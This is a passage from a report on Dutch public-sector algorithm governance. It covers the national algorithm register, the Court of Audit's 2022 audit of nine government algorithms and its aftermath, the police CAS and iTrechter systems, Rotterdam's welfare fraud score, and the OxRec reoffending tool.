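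By the summer of 2025 only category A still had that date. After a motion by the member of parliament Six Dijkstra, each ministry sent parliament its own timetable for category B. The health minister wanted every body that had such algorithms to publish at least one by the end of 2025 and the rest in 2026. In *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), the economic affairs minister set a similar first target and promised the rest by March 2026. The education minister set a deadline of 1 July 2026.

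The remaining deadline was easy to meet because ministries reported few high-risk systems. The health ministry said it used none, the education ministry had identified none in its own services, and the economic affairs ministry's enterprise agency had one. These counts may be accurate, since few government algorithms fall under the AI Act's strictest rules. But the Court of Audit had warned in its survey that organisations have an incentive to classify systems as low-risk, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements. In that survey, agencies had rated 155 of the 287 systems in use or on trial as minimal risk and 30 as high.

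Deadlines seem to have prompted registration. The register gained about 63 entries a month between the end of August and the end of December 2025, and about 27 a month over the next five months. The monthly totals don't separate ministries from municipalities, so they don't show how many of the extra entries came from the bodies with a deadline.

Janssen wrote in 2023 that a legal duty to register algorithms would come within a year or two. In January 2025 members of parliament asked the government to look into one, and in August the Dutch government (2025) said in reply to a report by the data protection authority that it was exploring the idea. Van Marum answered on 9 September 2025, in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025), that he did not think the time was right yet for a legal duty.

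He argued that public bodies were already registering more and becoming more aware of the risks, and that the AI Act had made it clearer which systems needed attention. He proposed turning the Algorithm Framework, the government's guide to the rules for algorithms, into a set of norms that an independent IT auditor can test, instead of making registration a duty. A mayor and aldermen, for instance, would have to answer to the city council for the auditor's verdict, and supervisors would build on that. He also asked the government's internal auditors, the Auditdienst Rijk, to test the quality and completeness of the register's entries. Senators in the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, had asked who would make sure that agencies fill in all the relevant fields properly.

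The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, coordinates the supervision of algorithms. It urged the new cabinet to invest in the register, the framework and the supervisors. It also said that smaller organisations lag behind more often because they have little capacity left to control new technology after introducing it.

Whether a legal duty to register algorithms would help depends on why they are missing from the register. If agencies know what they run and prefer not to publish it, a duty would give a supervisor something to enforce. Open State found some of this reluctance, reporting that officials see openness about algorithms as a risk and wait for one another to take the lead. If agencies don't know what they run, a duty might mainly produce hasty entries. There is also good evidence that agencies lack this knowledge. One organisation told the Court that it could easily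 buy AI without realising it, as part of ordinary software. When the enterprise agency, which had registered four algorithms, set up a task force to look for more, it found 38. The economic affairs minister said that the IT staff who would do the registering are scarce and also have old systems to replace.

A legal duty to register also wouldn't solve the classification problem, because an agency that decides for itself which of its algorithms have an impact could comply by deciding that few do. Van Marum acknowledged that complete and correct registration depends on solid supervision. That is a good argument for his auditors but not against a duty, since an auditor can be much firmer about a missing entry if the law requires one.

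### Nieuwenhuizen's study: who finds the register useful

Nieuwenhuizen provides the most direct evidence on what the register does, drawing on 27 interviews and 33 policy documents. The study tested two views. Sceptics, whose view resembles that of Cath and Jansen, expect governments to disclose only politically harmless algorithms, in little useful detail. Optimists, whose view resembles Floridi's, expect registers to increase trust.

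The sceptics were right that public bodies choose what to disclose and that the entries give watchdogs and oversight authorities little help. But Nieuwenhuizen thought the sceptics had overlooked the indirect effects that registers can have inside the organisations that fill them.

The study is small and fairly early. *AI Registers for Public Organizations*, an October 2023 presentation by Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, listed 20 interviews: six with responsible managers, seven with people at oversight authorities and seven with watchdogs. If these are among the study's 27, as seems likely, most of its interviews took place when the national register had fewer than 300 entries and was not yet in its final form. Some interviewees might judge the register more favourably now. Van Marum told parliament in 2025 that it increasingly served supervisors and researchers as well as citizens, though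 he gave no example.

More recent research suggests that a fuller register would still not give outside readers everything they need. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with eight people from a Dutch municipality, municipal ombudsmen and civil society organisations to study the city's entry for Avola, a program that applies welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible. The entry is good by Dutch standards. It covers the data, the legal articles, the caseworker's role, the complaints procedure and the impact assessments.

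The participants mapped how the system works and who controls it, and the researchers used the maps to look for ways it could go wrong. They identified potential hazards that they could not have seen from the entry alone. For example, the program might get worse without anyone noticing, or an applicant might have no real way to contest a wrong decision. No one had found these faults in Avola. The group needed help from the city's staff to identify the hazards, which an ordinary reader does not have.

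Disclosure can also be selective in its timing. In July 2025 the health ministry's published algorithms included the WhatsApp tool and a program for standardising spreadsheets. They did not yet include the Dutch Healthcare Authority's system for classifying patients by the care they need, which had already attracted repeated media attention and a court case. The authority planned to register it by the end of the year. The delay may not have been deliberate, since the two organisations made their inventories separately, but it meant that people were disputing the system before it had a register entry.

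### The disciplining effect, agency by agency

The remaining hope is that the register has a disciplining effect, which de Troya and colleagues describe as three steps: an organisation takes stock of its algorithms, identifies their risks and makes sure that it has measures against them. Only the last step would change an algorithm in operation. *Beyond transparency*, a Compact article on the early register, had similarly argued that the register's true value lay in governance and risk management, because a public list alone would not give the public real oversight.

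The consumer authority ACM is the best-known example of the first step. By its own account, registration prompted staff to update their internal list, and the figures partly support this. According to the economic affairs ministry, ACM had about 50 algorithms in August 2025 and had published two of them. Digital Government reported that it had published 15 by February 2026.

ACM is also an easy case. It had classified none of its algorithms in category A or B, so all 15 of its entries were voluntary and it could choose which to publish. Board member Martijn Ridderbos explained that some entries are deliberately general because companies under investigation could exploit the details. ACM had set up a task force for data and algorithms in early 2023, about a year before it began to work with the register. It was already getting organised, which is perhaps why it found registration useful.

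The enterprise agency, which supports businesses with subsidies and advice, is a stronger example because it had more algorithms to find. Its task force identified 38, and the agency published nine of them. One was a high-risk AI system and four others were impactful algorithms. People affected by those five could not previously have read about them in the register. The agency was also setting up a procedure to ensure that it publishes new algorithms. The minister's letter is inconsistent about the agency's total, giving ten entries on one page and 13 on another.

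Staff at the health ministry now go through the register with each department several times a year, as part of the regular planning of new IT. This lasting change in how the ministry works is probably the most valuable discipline registration can bring, because it happens while people are still making decisions about a system. So far, though, staff use these meetings to check whether the register is up to date, and the minister mentions no system that changed after one.

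Officials took stock in all three cases, but the evidence for the second step is thin. The economic affairs ministry expected to need a human rights impact assessment before it could classify some of its software, which would at least make someone write down the risks. There is no named example of the third step. Agencies would have had good reason to mention one, since they were reporting to a parliament that wanted to hear that the register worked, but they may also have been reluctant to admit that an algorithm had needed repair.

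Van Marum himself attributed the growing awareness to the register, the Algorithm Framework, the human rights impact assessment and the AI Act together. An agency that expects to fall under the AI Act has to make an inventory anyway. The register may have brought some of that work forward and made it visible, which is useful but falls short of the promised disciplining effect.

### No change traced to a reader

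In their 2025 letters, the ministers for health and economic affairs and the state secretary do not name any algorithm that a public body changed or withdrew because an outsider had read its entry. Open State doesn't describe such a case either, though it would have had good reason to publicize one. None of them set out to trace the effects of individual entries, so this is weaker evidence that no such case exists than a search that found nothing would be. An official who corrects something after a reader's email may not tell anyone.

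The stories that Open State does tell show how people usually come across a government algorithm. One woman with a disabled parking permit registered her new car with her municipality, then got two parking fines because the new number plate had not reached the system. She learned of the problem from the fines and complained about them. The municipality cancelled one, but its response dealt with her case and not the software. A man who thought the official valuation of his home was too high made progress only when he brought in the ombudsman, and the valuation did not change.

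Outsiders have had more influence on the register itself. Open State and several academic researchers have analyzed it and published what was missing, and members of parliament have passed motions that forced ministries to produce timetables.

Van Marum's letter of November 2025 sets out a plan that could bring register entries to the people with most reason to read them. If an automated risk selection leads to a check, and the check leads to a decision against someone, the decision must mention the selection. He would prefer it also to link to general information, such as the register entry. Someone who has lost a benefit, and has a right to object, would then know which algorithm was involved. People whom a check clears would receive no such decision. The plan gives priority to checks for fraud and other irregularities. Van Marum warned that the necessary changes would be very difficult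 for some agencies, or not fully feasible, and promised parliament a progress report before the summer of 2026.

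## The Netherlands Court of Audit: nine algorithms and what happened to them

On 18 May 2022, seven months before the national register went online, the Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit of nine algorithms that the Dutch government was using, and six failed. The agencies replied in writing, and ministers answered three rounds of questions from parliament over the next six months. Their answers show how the government responded to each failure.

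### A test in five parts

The Court had built the test the year before, in consultation with many public bodies, because the government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, according to the Court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The Court took most of the requirements from rules that agencies already had to follow, such as privacy law and the government's information security standard.

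The framework has five parts. For governance, the auditors check whether the agency has assigned responsibilities, weighed the risks, made firm agreements with any supplier and monitored the algorithm's performance. For the model and its data, they check whether the agency looks for bias in the algorithm's calculations and in the records it uses. The privacy part covers the data protection impact assessment, the public privacy policy and whether the agency collects more data than it needs. The fourth part covers IT general controls, the safeguards on access, changes and backups. The fifth part is ethics, which the Court does not score separately. It linked four principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability) to the risks in the other parts, so it assesses fairness, for example, largely through the bias checks.

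For each risk, the auditors judged whether the agency's safeguards were effective, partly effective or ineffective. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one of the main elements. An agency with good data and clear responsibilities could therefore fail because it could not show who had access to the software. The test measures how well an agency controls an algorithm, not how often the algorithm is right.

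### The nine algorithms

The full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), describes how the Court selected the algorithms. The Court began with the inventory from its 2021 audit and added examples from researchers, the national ombudsman, the press and its own audit teams. From these it chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be handling badly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex techniques. The Court warned that its results could not be generalised to the whole government because it had selected for risk.

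The Court audited only algorithms that were in use, which ruled out two it had initially selected. One was the risk model from the childcare benefits scandal, which the Benefits department had stopped using in July 2020. The other was a pilot that looked for misuse of personal care budgets, which the health minister had halted. The Court used both cases to point out that stopping an algorithm has drawbacks, because staff then have to check more files by hand and receive fewer warnings of misuse.

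| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Can it decide alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence authority (CBR) | Applies medical rules to doctors' findings to judge whether someone is fit to drive | Yes | Passed |
| Fine collection agency (CJIB) | Finds the name and address behind a number plate, so that a fine reaches the right person | No | Passed |
| Inlichtingenbureau, which matches data for municipalities | Warns municipalities if, for example, someone on welfare also receives it elsewhere | No | Passed |
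| Social Insurance Bank | Works out a state pension from the years someone lived or worked in the Netherlands | Yes | Failed |
| Benefits department | Applies the legal rules for housing benefit | Yes | Failed |
| Enterprise agency | Scores businesses' applications for pandemic support by risk | Yes | Failed |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the size and position of the head in a passport photo | No | Failed |
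| Directorate-General for Migration | Searches for foreign nationals who may already be registered, allowing for inexact matches | No | Failed |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | Failed |

The four algorithms that can decide alone can only approve applications. If an application does not meet all the conditions or looks risky, an official takes over. Only the passport photo checker and the police system were technically complex, and neither made decisions. The three algorithms that passed the audit were all technically simple.

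An algorithm could pass the audit without anyone knowing how useful it was. The Inlichtingenbureau's algorithm passed, but in October 2022 the state secretary for digitisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, told the lower house of parliament that there were no figures on how often municipalities acted on the bureau's warnings or how often the warnings were correct (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022). The social affairs ministry had asked the bureau for more information, partly because of the Court's work.

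### Why six failed

All six had weak IT general controls. At the enterprise agency, the Benefits department and the Social Insurance Bank, this was the main fault. They could not adequately show that only the staff who needed access had it, or that only authorised staff could change the algorithm. Someone could therefore alter the rules or the data unnoticed, and people could then lose money they are entitled to. The Court did not report that this had happened, and Van Huffelen told parliament that inquiries had found no incidents caused by poor controls.

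The other three failed on several counts. The identity data office had outsourced the development and management of its photo checker under a contract that did not clearly cover how the algorithm should work. The office could not check whether the software still worked properly, and it did not know which features of a photo the software used. The Court warned that the software might reject photos of people of certain nationalities more often without the office noticing. The migration directorate had also outsourced its search tool without proper agreements. The police had not checked their system for bias, and neither they nor the identity data office had carried out a data protection impact assessment.

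Most of the nine organisations did not check their algorithms for bias, including some whose algorithms passed the audit. The Court found that not all the organisations had the expertise to do so. It could not rule out unfair treatment of some groups, but it did not conclude that any had occurred.

The Court made four recommendations to the cabinet. Two repeated its 2021 advice to put agreements with suppliers in writing and monitor them, and to protect each algorithm with IT controls designed for it. The Court also asked for continuous bias checks, and for ministers to pay attention to algorithms when they supervise arm's-length public bodies.

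### The replies

Van Huffelen responded to the draft a week before publication. Her letter, the interior ministry's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), addressed whether the six algorithms should keep running while the agencies repaired them, which the Court's recommendations had not covered. All six stayed in use after she consulted the ministries' chief information officers and privacy officials and reported that their assessments gave enough assurance to continue.

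The people who made these assessments worked for the agencies or their ministries, so no outsider judged whether to stop using the algorithms. They also had good reasons to continue. The enterprise agency's model had helped process 722,000 applications for pandemic support, and the agency had decided almost half of them within a week. The government estimated that without the model it would have needed more than 400 extra specialists in the busiest weeks.

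| Algorithm | Main finding | Agency's reply, May 2022 | Answers to parliament, October 2022 | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport photos (identity data office) | No control over the supplier's software; no impact assessment | Had done the assessment and set rules for the supplier; would finish the rest within six months | The software only advises, and an official decides | In use, October 2022 |
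| Pandemic support (enterprise agency) | Weak IT controls | Had solved the privacy point and taken extra measures on three others | The scheme would have been unworkable without it | In use, October 2022 |
| Housing benefit (Benefits department) | Weak IT controls | Accepted the risk, relying on its general IT controls | The rules directly translate the law | In use, October 2022 |
| State pension (Social Insurance Bank) | Weak IT controls | Disputed that the test suited simple software; was taking measures to meet it | An official checks any application that fails the conditions | In use, October 2022 |
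| Search for foreign nationals (migration directorate) | Poor agreements with the supplier; weak IT controls | Called the risks acceptable; supplier to meet security rules by the end of 2022 | Questioned the verdict, but promised an impact analysis | In use, October 2022 |
| Crime prediction (police) | No bias check; no impact assessment; too much data | Disputed the legal test and the level of risk; had blocked some data | Working on every point; the Court had found 23 safeguards effective | Withdrawn, December 2025 |

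#### Fixed

The identity data office made the clearest repairs. It carried out the missing impact assessment, set requirements for its supplier and began checking that they were met. It also barred the supplier from changing the algorithm without the office's knowledge. Unlike the impact assessment, which is a document, this rule changes how the algorithm is run, because it gives the office control over a system whose workings it could not see before.

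The office wrote that it had made these changes because of the audit. The changes match the Court's findings, and the office had finished them by the time its ministry replied to the draft. This is among the best evidence that an audit caused a change, but the account comes from the office itself, which wanted to show that it could safely keep using the software.

The enterprise agency also reported that it had resolved the privacy finding and taken further measures on IT controls, but it gave no details.

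#### Promised

The identity data office said that some improvements, such as a register of its algorithms, would take up to six months. The migration directorate promised that its IT supplier would fully meet the government's security standard by the end of 2022. The directorate described this as part of a large project that was already under way, so the audit can't be credited with starting it. The impact analysis that the justice ministry's state secretary promised in October is more clearly a response to the Court.

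#### Accepted as a risk

The Benefits department argued that its housing benefit rules are part of a larger IT system, whose general arrangements for access, changes and backups also protect the rules. Its security and privacy officials analysed the remaining risks, and the department signed an agreement to accept them.

The Court had already rejected this reasoning when it complained that agencies too often pointed to general controls and recommended controls aimed specifically at the algorithm. In October Van Huffelen nevertheless told parliament that she had chosen a general approach, because algorithms could not be separated from other IT systems. In May she had thanked the Court for its recommendations, but she did not follow this one.

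One argument for her choice is that separate controls for each program would cost a great deal. The software that applies the rules for housing benefit is ordinary administrative software, and the Court's definition of an algorithm is broad enough to cover nearly all such programs. But general controls only help if they work, and the Court had found that the agencies could not adequately show that theirs did.

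#### Disputed

The Social Insurance Bank thought the framework was mainly meant for software that learns, whereas the bank's software follows fixed rules. It argued that it already managed access and changes by another recognised method. The justice ministry's state secretary did not understand why the Court treated a simple search tool for foreign nationals as high-risk, or how it could be biased. The tool returns a percentage for how well a person's details match an existing record, and officials decide whether the record belongs to that person.

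The ministry went further and told parliament that the tool contained no data that could lead to bias, which is a strong claim to make without a test. A tool that compares personal details could compare some kinds of names less accurately than others, even if it does not record anyone's origin.

The Court noticed that several agencies disagreed with findings that the state secretary, Van Huffelen, had accepted. In an afterword, it called the replies from the migration directorate and the police worrying, and suggested that the responsible minister ask both to deal with the risks. Van Huffelen coordinated digital policy but could not give orders to other ministers' agencies. When parliament asked her how the algorithms performed, she replied that each minister had to provide that information for their own agencies.

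### The police system that predicted crime

The police system, the Criminaliteits Anticipatie Systeem or CAS, has the best-documented later history. Once a week it estimated which small squares of the map were likely to see certain crimes, and when. Local teams chose up to four problems each and used the forecasts to plan patrols or other measures, such as asking a housing association to replace old locks. The justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022) that 160 teams were using CAS against burglary in November 2022, and 71 against nuisance caused by young people.

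CAS calculated its forecasts from past crime and features of each location. The Court was concerned that past crime figures partly reflect past policing. If officers once patrolled a neighbourhood more heavily, they will have recorded more crime there, and a system that learns from those records will send them back. The police answered that they had designed CAS to avoid this loop by relying mainly on reports from the public.

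This answers part of the objection. The minister admitted that reports from the public could also be biased, and the police were still investigating how much of the data came from their own observations. The problem is probably greatest for offences such as drug dealing, which often have no victim to report them.

#### The wrong law

The police's main legal objection was that the Court had tested CAS against the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law, although a separate Dutch law covers police data. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius agreed in November, saying that the two laws exclude each other, so nobody can test police data processing against the European regulation. She said she could not predict what the Court would have found under the Dutch law.

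The objection is only partly convincing. Both laws require an impact assessment in certain circumstances, and the police themselves had decided that CAS did not meet the conditions because its output could not be traced to individuals. Even if they were right, the choice of law does not explain why they could not show that they had checked for bias, or why their IT controls fell short.

The minister also argued that the Court's report made CAS look worse than it was. In its detailed assessment, the Court had judged 23 of the police's safeguards fully effective. Where the Court found fault, the minister said, the police had usually taken a measure but not documented it well enough. An unrecorded check may still prevent harm, but neither the Court nor parliament can rely on it.

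#### What the police changed

Two changes to the data, of differing importance, date from around the time of the audit. The national statistics office used to send the police a dataset that included the percentage of "non-Western" immigrants in each neighbourhood. The police said that they removed this figure after receiving it and that CAS never used it. After talks with the auditors, they blocked it at the source. Both the police and the minister attributed the decision to those talks, so the audit clearly caused it, but by the police's account the change did not affect the forecasts.

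The other change did affect the data CAS used. Until the end of 2022, it used neighbourhood statistics on incomes, ages, households and social and economic status, according to the justice minister, Van Weel (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*. These could act as stand-ins for origin, so removing them matters more to anyone worried about discrimination. Van Weel did not explain why the police dropped them. In June 2022, his predecessor had told parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), that the police were working on using as little data as possible, alongside their response to the Court's advice. The timing suggests that the audit contributed. But Amnesty International had also warned that CAS could reinforce existing prejudices, and Van Weel wrote that the police had altered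 the algorithm several times partly because of such concerns.

Yeşilgöz-Zegerius also told parliament in June 2022 that she had asked the police to check the model and the data again, and that the police were developing a method for detecting bias with the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. In 2026 a member of parliament asked her successor, Van Weel, whether he could rule out that neighbourhoods with many residents of migrant background had received extra attention. He did not mention a bias test. He answered that reports of crime had formed the basis of the forecasts, which might have led to closer supervision in some neighbourhoods.

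In November 2022, after the audit, the police were also preparing an impact assessment for CAS, although they still believed that the law did not require one. By June 2024 they had listed a human rights impact assessment in the system's Algorithm Register entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* (2024). They had filed the system under "Other algorithms" rather than "impactful", in line with their view that it posed little risk.

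#### The withdrawal

The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025, a little over ten years after it started. They announced this on 12 December in an update to the Algorithm Register's entry *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* (2025), and said they had decided on it after one of their regular evaluations. The newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that the police had dropped the system quietly, and a member of parliament, El Abassi, submitted questions on 26 February. The update had been public for eleven weeks by then, but it evidently had not brought the withdrawal to parliament's attention.

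Van Weel answered on 30 March 2026 that the police had started to tighten their management of AI about a year and a half earlier, including continuous legal, technical and ethical checks. The criteria set for CAS no longer met current standards. Some teams had found CAS useful, but its exact operational value was unclear, and the police had concluded that the benefits did not justify the work needed to repair it.

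He did not mention the Court. Three and a half years had passed since its audit, and the police had defended CAS for much of that time. Other pressures had also grown, including the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets strict requirements for some systems that predict crime. NL Times' *RTI-G* reports that by August 2023 the police had already dropped another prediction tool, which estimated which people would become violent. That tool was not among the Court's nine, so the police were evidently willing to abandon such systems without an audit of this kind.

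Still, the Court had reported several of the relevant faults in 2022. It found that agencies paid too little attention to regularly checking whether an algorithm still met its goals, and its summary chart marked the police's monitoring as a risk. The Court may also have influenced the standards that CAS later failed. In October 2022 Van Huffelen called the Court's framework an important building block for the government-wide guide to using algorithms that she was preparing.

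Most plausibly, the audit led to better safeguards, probably led to the use of less data, and made CAS harder to defend. The police decided to stop using CAS in a later review, when they weighed the cost of repairs against a benefit they couldn't measure. Evidence that it prevented burglaries would have given them a good reason to pay for the repairs.

### Customs and iTrechter

The Court kept auditing algorithms after 2022 and surveyed the AI systems of central government in 2024. For its review of the government's work in 2025, it announced in a letter to parliament (Algemene Rekenkamer (2026)) that it would examine algorithms at customs and the police. It published the results in May 2026 as part of its annual reports on the ministries.

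The customs algorithm helps check exports of strategic goods, such as products with a possible military use. In Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), the Court called for improvements to the algorithm and rated the export control policy as mediocre. It repeated the finding in its report on foreign trade, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek BHO*, because two ministers share responsibility for the subject. Judging the algorithm as part of a whole policy may help to get a minister's attention, but it makes it harder to tell later whether the audit led to a change in the algorithm.

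The police algorithm, iTrechter, analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. The police write profiles of patterns of criminal behaviour, and iTrechter searches the data for matches, or "hits". The Court looked at how a motorway patrol team uses it. When a car produces a hit, officers decide from experience whether to follow it up, and they must see further suspicious behaviour before they may use their powers.

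The Court tested how the police handled 48 risks and concluded that they controlled most of them fully or partly (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)*, 2026). A public prosecutor must approve each profile before the police use it, and no profile may run for more than a year. The motorway team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them and corrects mistakes quickly. These safeguards apply to the algorithm's daily use.

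The remaining faults are familiar from 2022.

| Subject | CAS, 2022 | iTrechter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | None; the police argued that the law did not require one | None, although the Court states that the law requires one |
| Unequal treatment | No adequate check for bias | No measures against indirect discrimination |
| Data | Received more than it needed | No explicit case for why the data were necessary in about half the profiles examined |
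| Results | Operational value still unclear in 2026 | Police do not generally track what hits lead to |

Indirect discrimination occurs when a feature that looks neutral singles out one group more than others. For example, if people from a certain group often drive the same routes as smugglers, a profile based on routes may lead officers to stop many of them without cause. The police told the Court that they adjust a profile when they notice such an effect, but that depends on someone noticing. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026), the Court distinguished this from direct discrimination, and found that the police reduced the risk of direct discrimination by justifying the features in each profile with objective information.

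The system's software is so outdated that, in the worst case, it could break down beyond repair, and the police have been planning to replace it for five years. Its age also meant that the police could not always show that it was secure.

Four years after the Court criticised the police for not having assessed the privacy risks of one predictive system, CAS, they were running another, iTrechter, which handles personal data on a large scale, also without an assessment. The similarities do not prove that the police ignored the earlier audit, because the systems are different and police managers may have repaired CAS without applying the lessons elsewhere. Van Weel told parliament in March 2026 that the police were gradually checking the quality and risks of their older algorithms internally, which may eventually catch such cases.

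The ministry's reply gave iTrechter little prominence. In a letter of 29 April 2026, Van Weel discussed the national security strategy, delays in criminal cases and convictions recorded under the wrong name, and covered algorithms only in an annex. Of these subjects, the Court's closing response returned only to the delays and the wrongly recorded convictions. A parliamentary committee did ask the Court five questions about iTrechter, which the Court answered on 9 June.

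### Whether the auditors come back

The Court promised in 2022 to follow progress on all its recommendations. How closely it tracks them depends on how it classifies the problem. In its annual reports, it can formally label a problem at a ministry a shortcoming (*onvolkomenheid*) or a serious shortcoming. It then checks every year whether the minister has analysed the causes, made a realistic plan and carried it out, and whether the measures work. If nothing improves, it can start a formal objection procedure.

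In its audit of 2024, the Court found weak IT controls in two of the prison service's systems for forensic care. A year later it found clear improvement and listed what the service still had to fix. The six algorithms lacked the same kinds of controls in 2022, so this case shows that the Court can follow up on such faults in detail.

The Court did not label the iTrechter findings a formal shortcoming. The police are a separate legal body, and the Court discusses them in the chapter "Outside the central government", apart from the ministry's formal shortcomings. In that chapter it reported no return visit to CAS and did not compare the two police systems. An algorithm can therefore have serious faults without coming under the Court's yearly checks.

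The Court also tracks what ministers have done with its recommendations in a public Progress Monitor. The monitor helps show whether ministers keep their promises, but a high rate of follow-up would not necessarily mean that many algorithms had changed. The 2022 recommendations, like those of 2021, covered the government as a whole, and a minister can follow such advice by publishing a guide or tightening a procedure.

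The Court's recommendations on algorithms also had uneven results. It had to repeat two of them within 16 months, and the state secretary then adopted one in a different form. The identity data office, however, repaired its supplier agreements almost at once. It had a specific finding about a system it controlled, and it could make the repair without giving up the software. The police also had specific findings, but they disputed the risk and the law, and their disagreement with the Court continued after the parliamentary questions of 2022.

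## Three risk scores that were stopped, and how long it took

The police withdrew CAS, their crime prediction system, three and a half years after the Court's audit, and gave their own reasons. The link between criticism and withdrawal is clearer in three other cases, though the time between them varied widely. Rotterdam suspended a welfare fraud score in the same year that its audit office criticised it. The Dutch probation service kept using a reoffending score for more than five years after a law professor warned that it might discriminate. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency was still using a benefit fraud score about six years after an inspectorate reported that it treated people unequally.

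### Rotterdam's welfare fraud score

From 2017 Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to check. The consultancy Accenture built the first version. The model was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations and turned 315 pieces of information about a person into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city investigated people with high scores and could then cut their benefits or demand repayment.

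The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published its criticism in *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") on 15 April 2021. The auditors warned that the score could be biased even though the model had no field for ethnic origin, because other inputs, such as how well someone spoke Dutch, could stand in for it. The financial newspaper FD told readers in its headline that they might be benefit fraudsters if they read or wrote poorly.

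Others took up the report within days. On 16 April two members of parliament questioned the interior ministry about it in *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet (beiden GroenLinks)* (Tweede Kamer, 2021). On 19 April the trade union FNV and a civil rights group asked the city council to halt all risk profiling of residents until it was clear whether and how the city could do it lawfully (FNV and Platform Burgerrechten, 2021). The mayor and aldermen accepted all the auditors' recommendations, and the city suspended the score before the end of the year.

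The suspension followed the warning by less than nine months, and the audit is the most likely cause. But the audit came at a favourable time. The national cabinet had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal exactly three months earlier, and few aldermen would have wanted to defend a fraud score that spring.

The city also wrote new rules. In July 2021 it proposed hiring an algorithm expert, giving its privacy officers more to do and setting up an advisory board on algorithms (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). The council adopted the first version of the rules in 2022. It also asked the auditors to look again, and their second report was much milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risicos AI deel 2*. The city was still answering that report in October 2024, when an alderman wrote to a council committee about the policy framework for algorithms (Gemeente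 Rotterdam, *Afdoening toezegging ‘Rapport Rekenkamer Rotterdam-kleur bekennen, vervolgonderzoek naar toepassing algoritmes’*, 2024). It revised the rules a year later, citing the audit, the advisory board's advice, its own experience and the EU's AI Act (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

Nobody outside the city had tested the model itself until Lighthouse Reports, which later examined Amsterdam's Smart Check, did so with the magazine WIRED. They published the results in March 2023. The reporters had obtained the model, and the city had accidentally left the training data in the files it released. By changing one characteristic at a time, they could see what raised a score. Women, parents and people who spoke Dutch poorly scored higher than otherwise similar people. Some inputs were caseworkers' impressions of a person. The model was also not much better than chance at finding people who had broken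 the rules.

The journalists measured the bias that the auditors had described as a risk. By then, the city had not used the score for more than a year, so the journalists' findings confirmed its decision to stop but did not contribute to it.

### OxRec, a reoffending score with two formulas swapped

Dutch prosecutors and judges ask the probation service for advice on suspects and convicted people. The service consists of Reclassering Nederland, the Salvation Army's probation branch and a foundation for people with addictions. Its staff recommend conditions such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places, and estimate whether the person will reoffend. From 2018 they had to complete OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, for every report. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), gives the most detailed account of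 how the tool worked.

OxRec has thirteen questions, including ones on age, sex, earlier violent offences, income, neighbourhood and drug use. Each answer adds to or subtracts from a total. For violent crime, for example, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. A formula then turns the total into the chance that the person will reoffend within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30 per cent counts as low, 30 to 50 per cent as medium and above 50 per cent as high. For violent reoffending the limits are 10 and 30 per cent. Staff compare the result with their own judgement and must give reasons if they depart from it. In 2023 and 2024 they used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year.

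#### The warning of 2020

In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, argued in a Dutch law journal that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service had left out a question on migration background to avoid that risk. But the tool still used a score for a person's neighbourhood, and in some neighbourhoods many residents have a migrant background. The newspaper Trouw reported the argument on 26 June, and Van Nispen, a Socialist Party MP, sent the government questions five days later.

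Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection, replied in August in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020) that the neighbourhood score selected people by social and economic status, not by ethnicity, and that it made the predictions more reliable. The probation service, in its own article, put the score's average effect at 0 to 2 per cent. These defences are hard to reconcile, because a score that hardly changes the result cannot add much accuracy. The inspectorate later made the same point against the service.

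Van Nispen had also asked whether the service could see the source code. Dekker replied that it had insight into the algorithm because the developers had published their methods in open journals. Those articles described the model, but the probation service's own software did not follow the published methods, and nothing in Dekker's answer suggests that anyone had checked whether it did.

Over the next five years the service took no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination, did no human rights assessment and kept the neighbourhood score. Jessica Westerik, the director of Reclassering Nederland, said in 2026 that it had taken the warning "very seriously" but had seen enough scientific evidence at the time to use neighbourhood and income, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026).

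#### What the inspectors found

The justice inspectorate investigated the service's algorithms from January to October 2025, its first investigation of any algorithm. The inspectors interviewed staff and read the program code and its version history. They found three faults in the software, all present since 2018.

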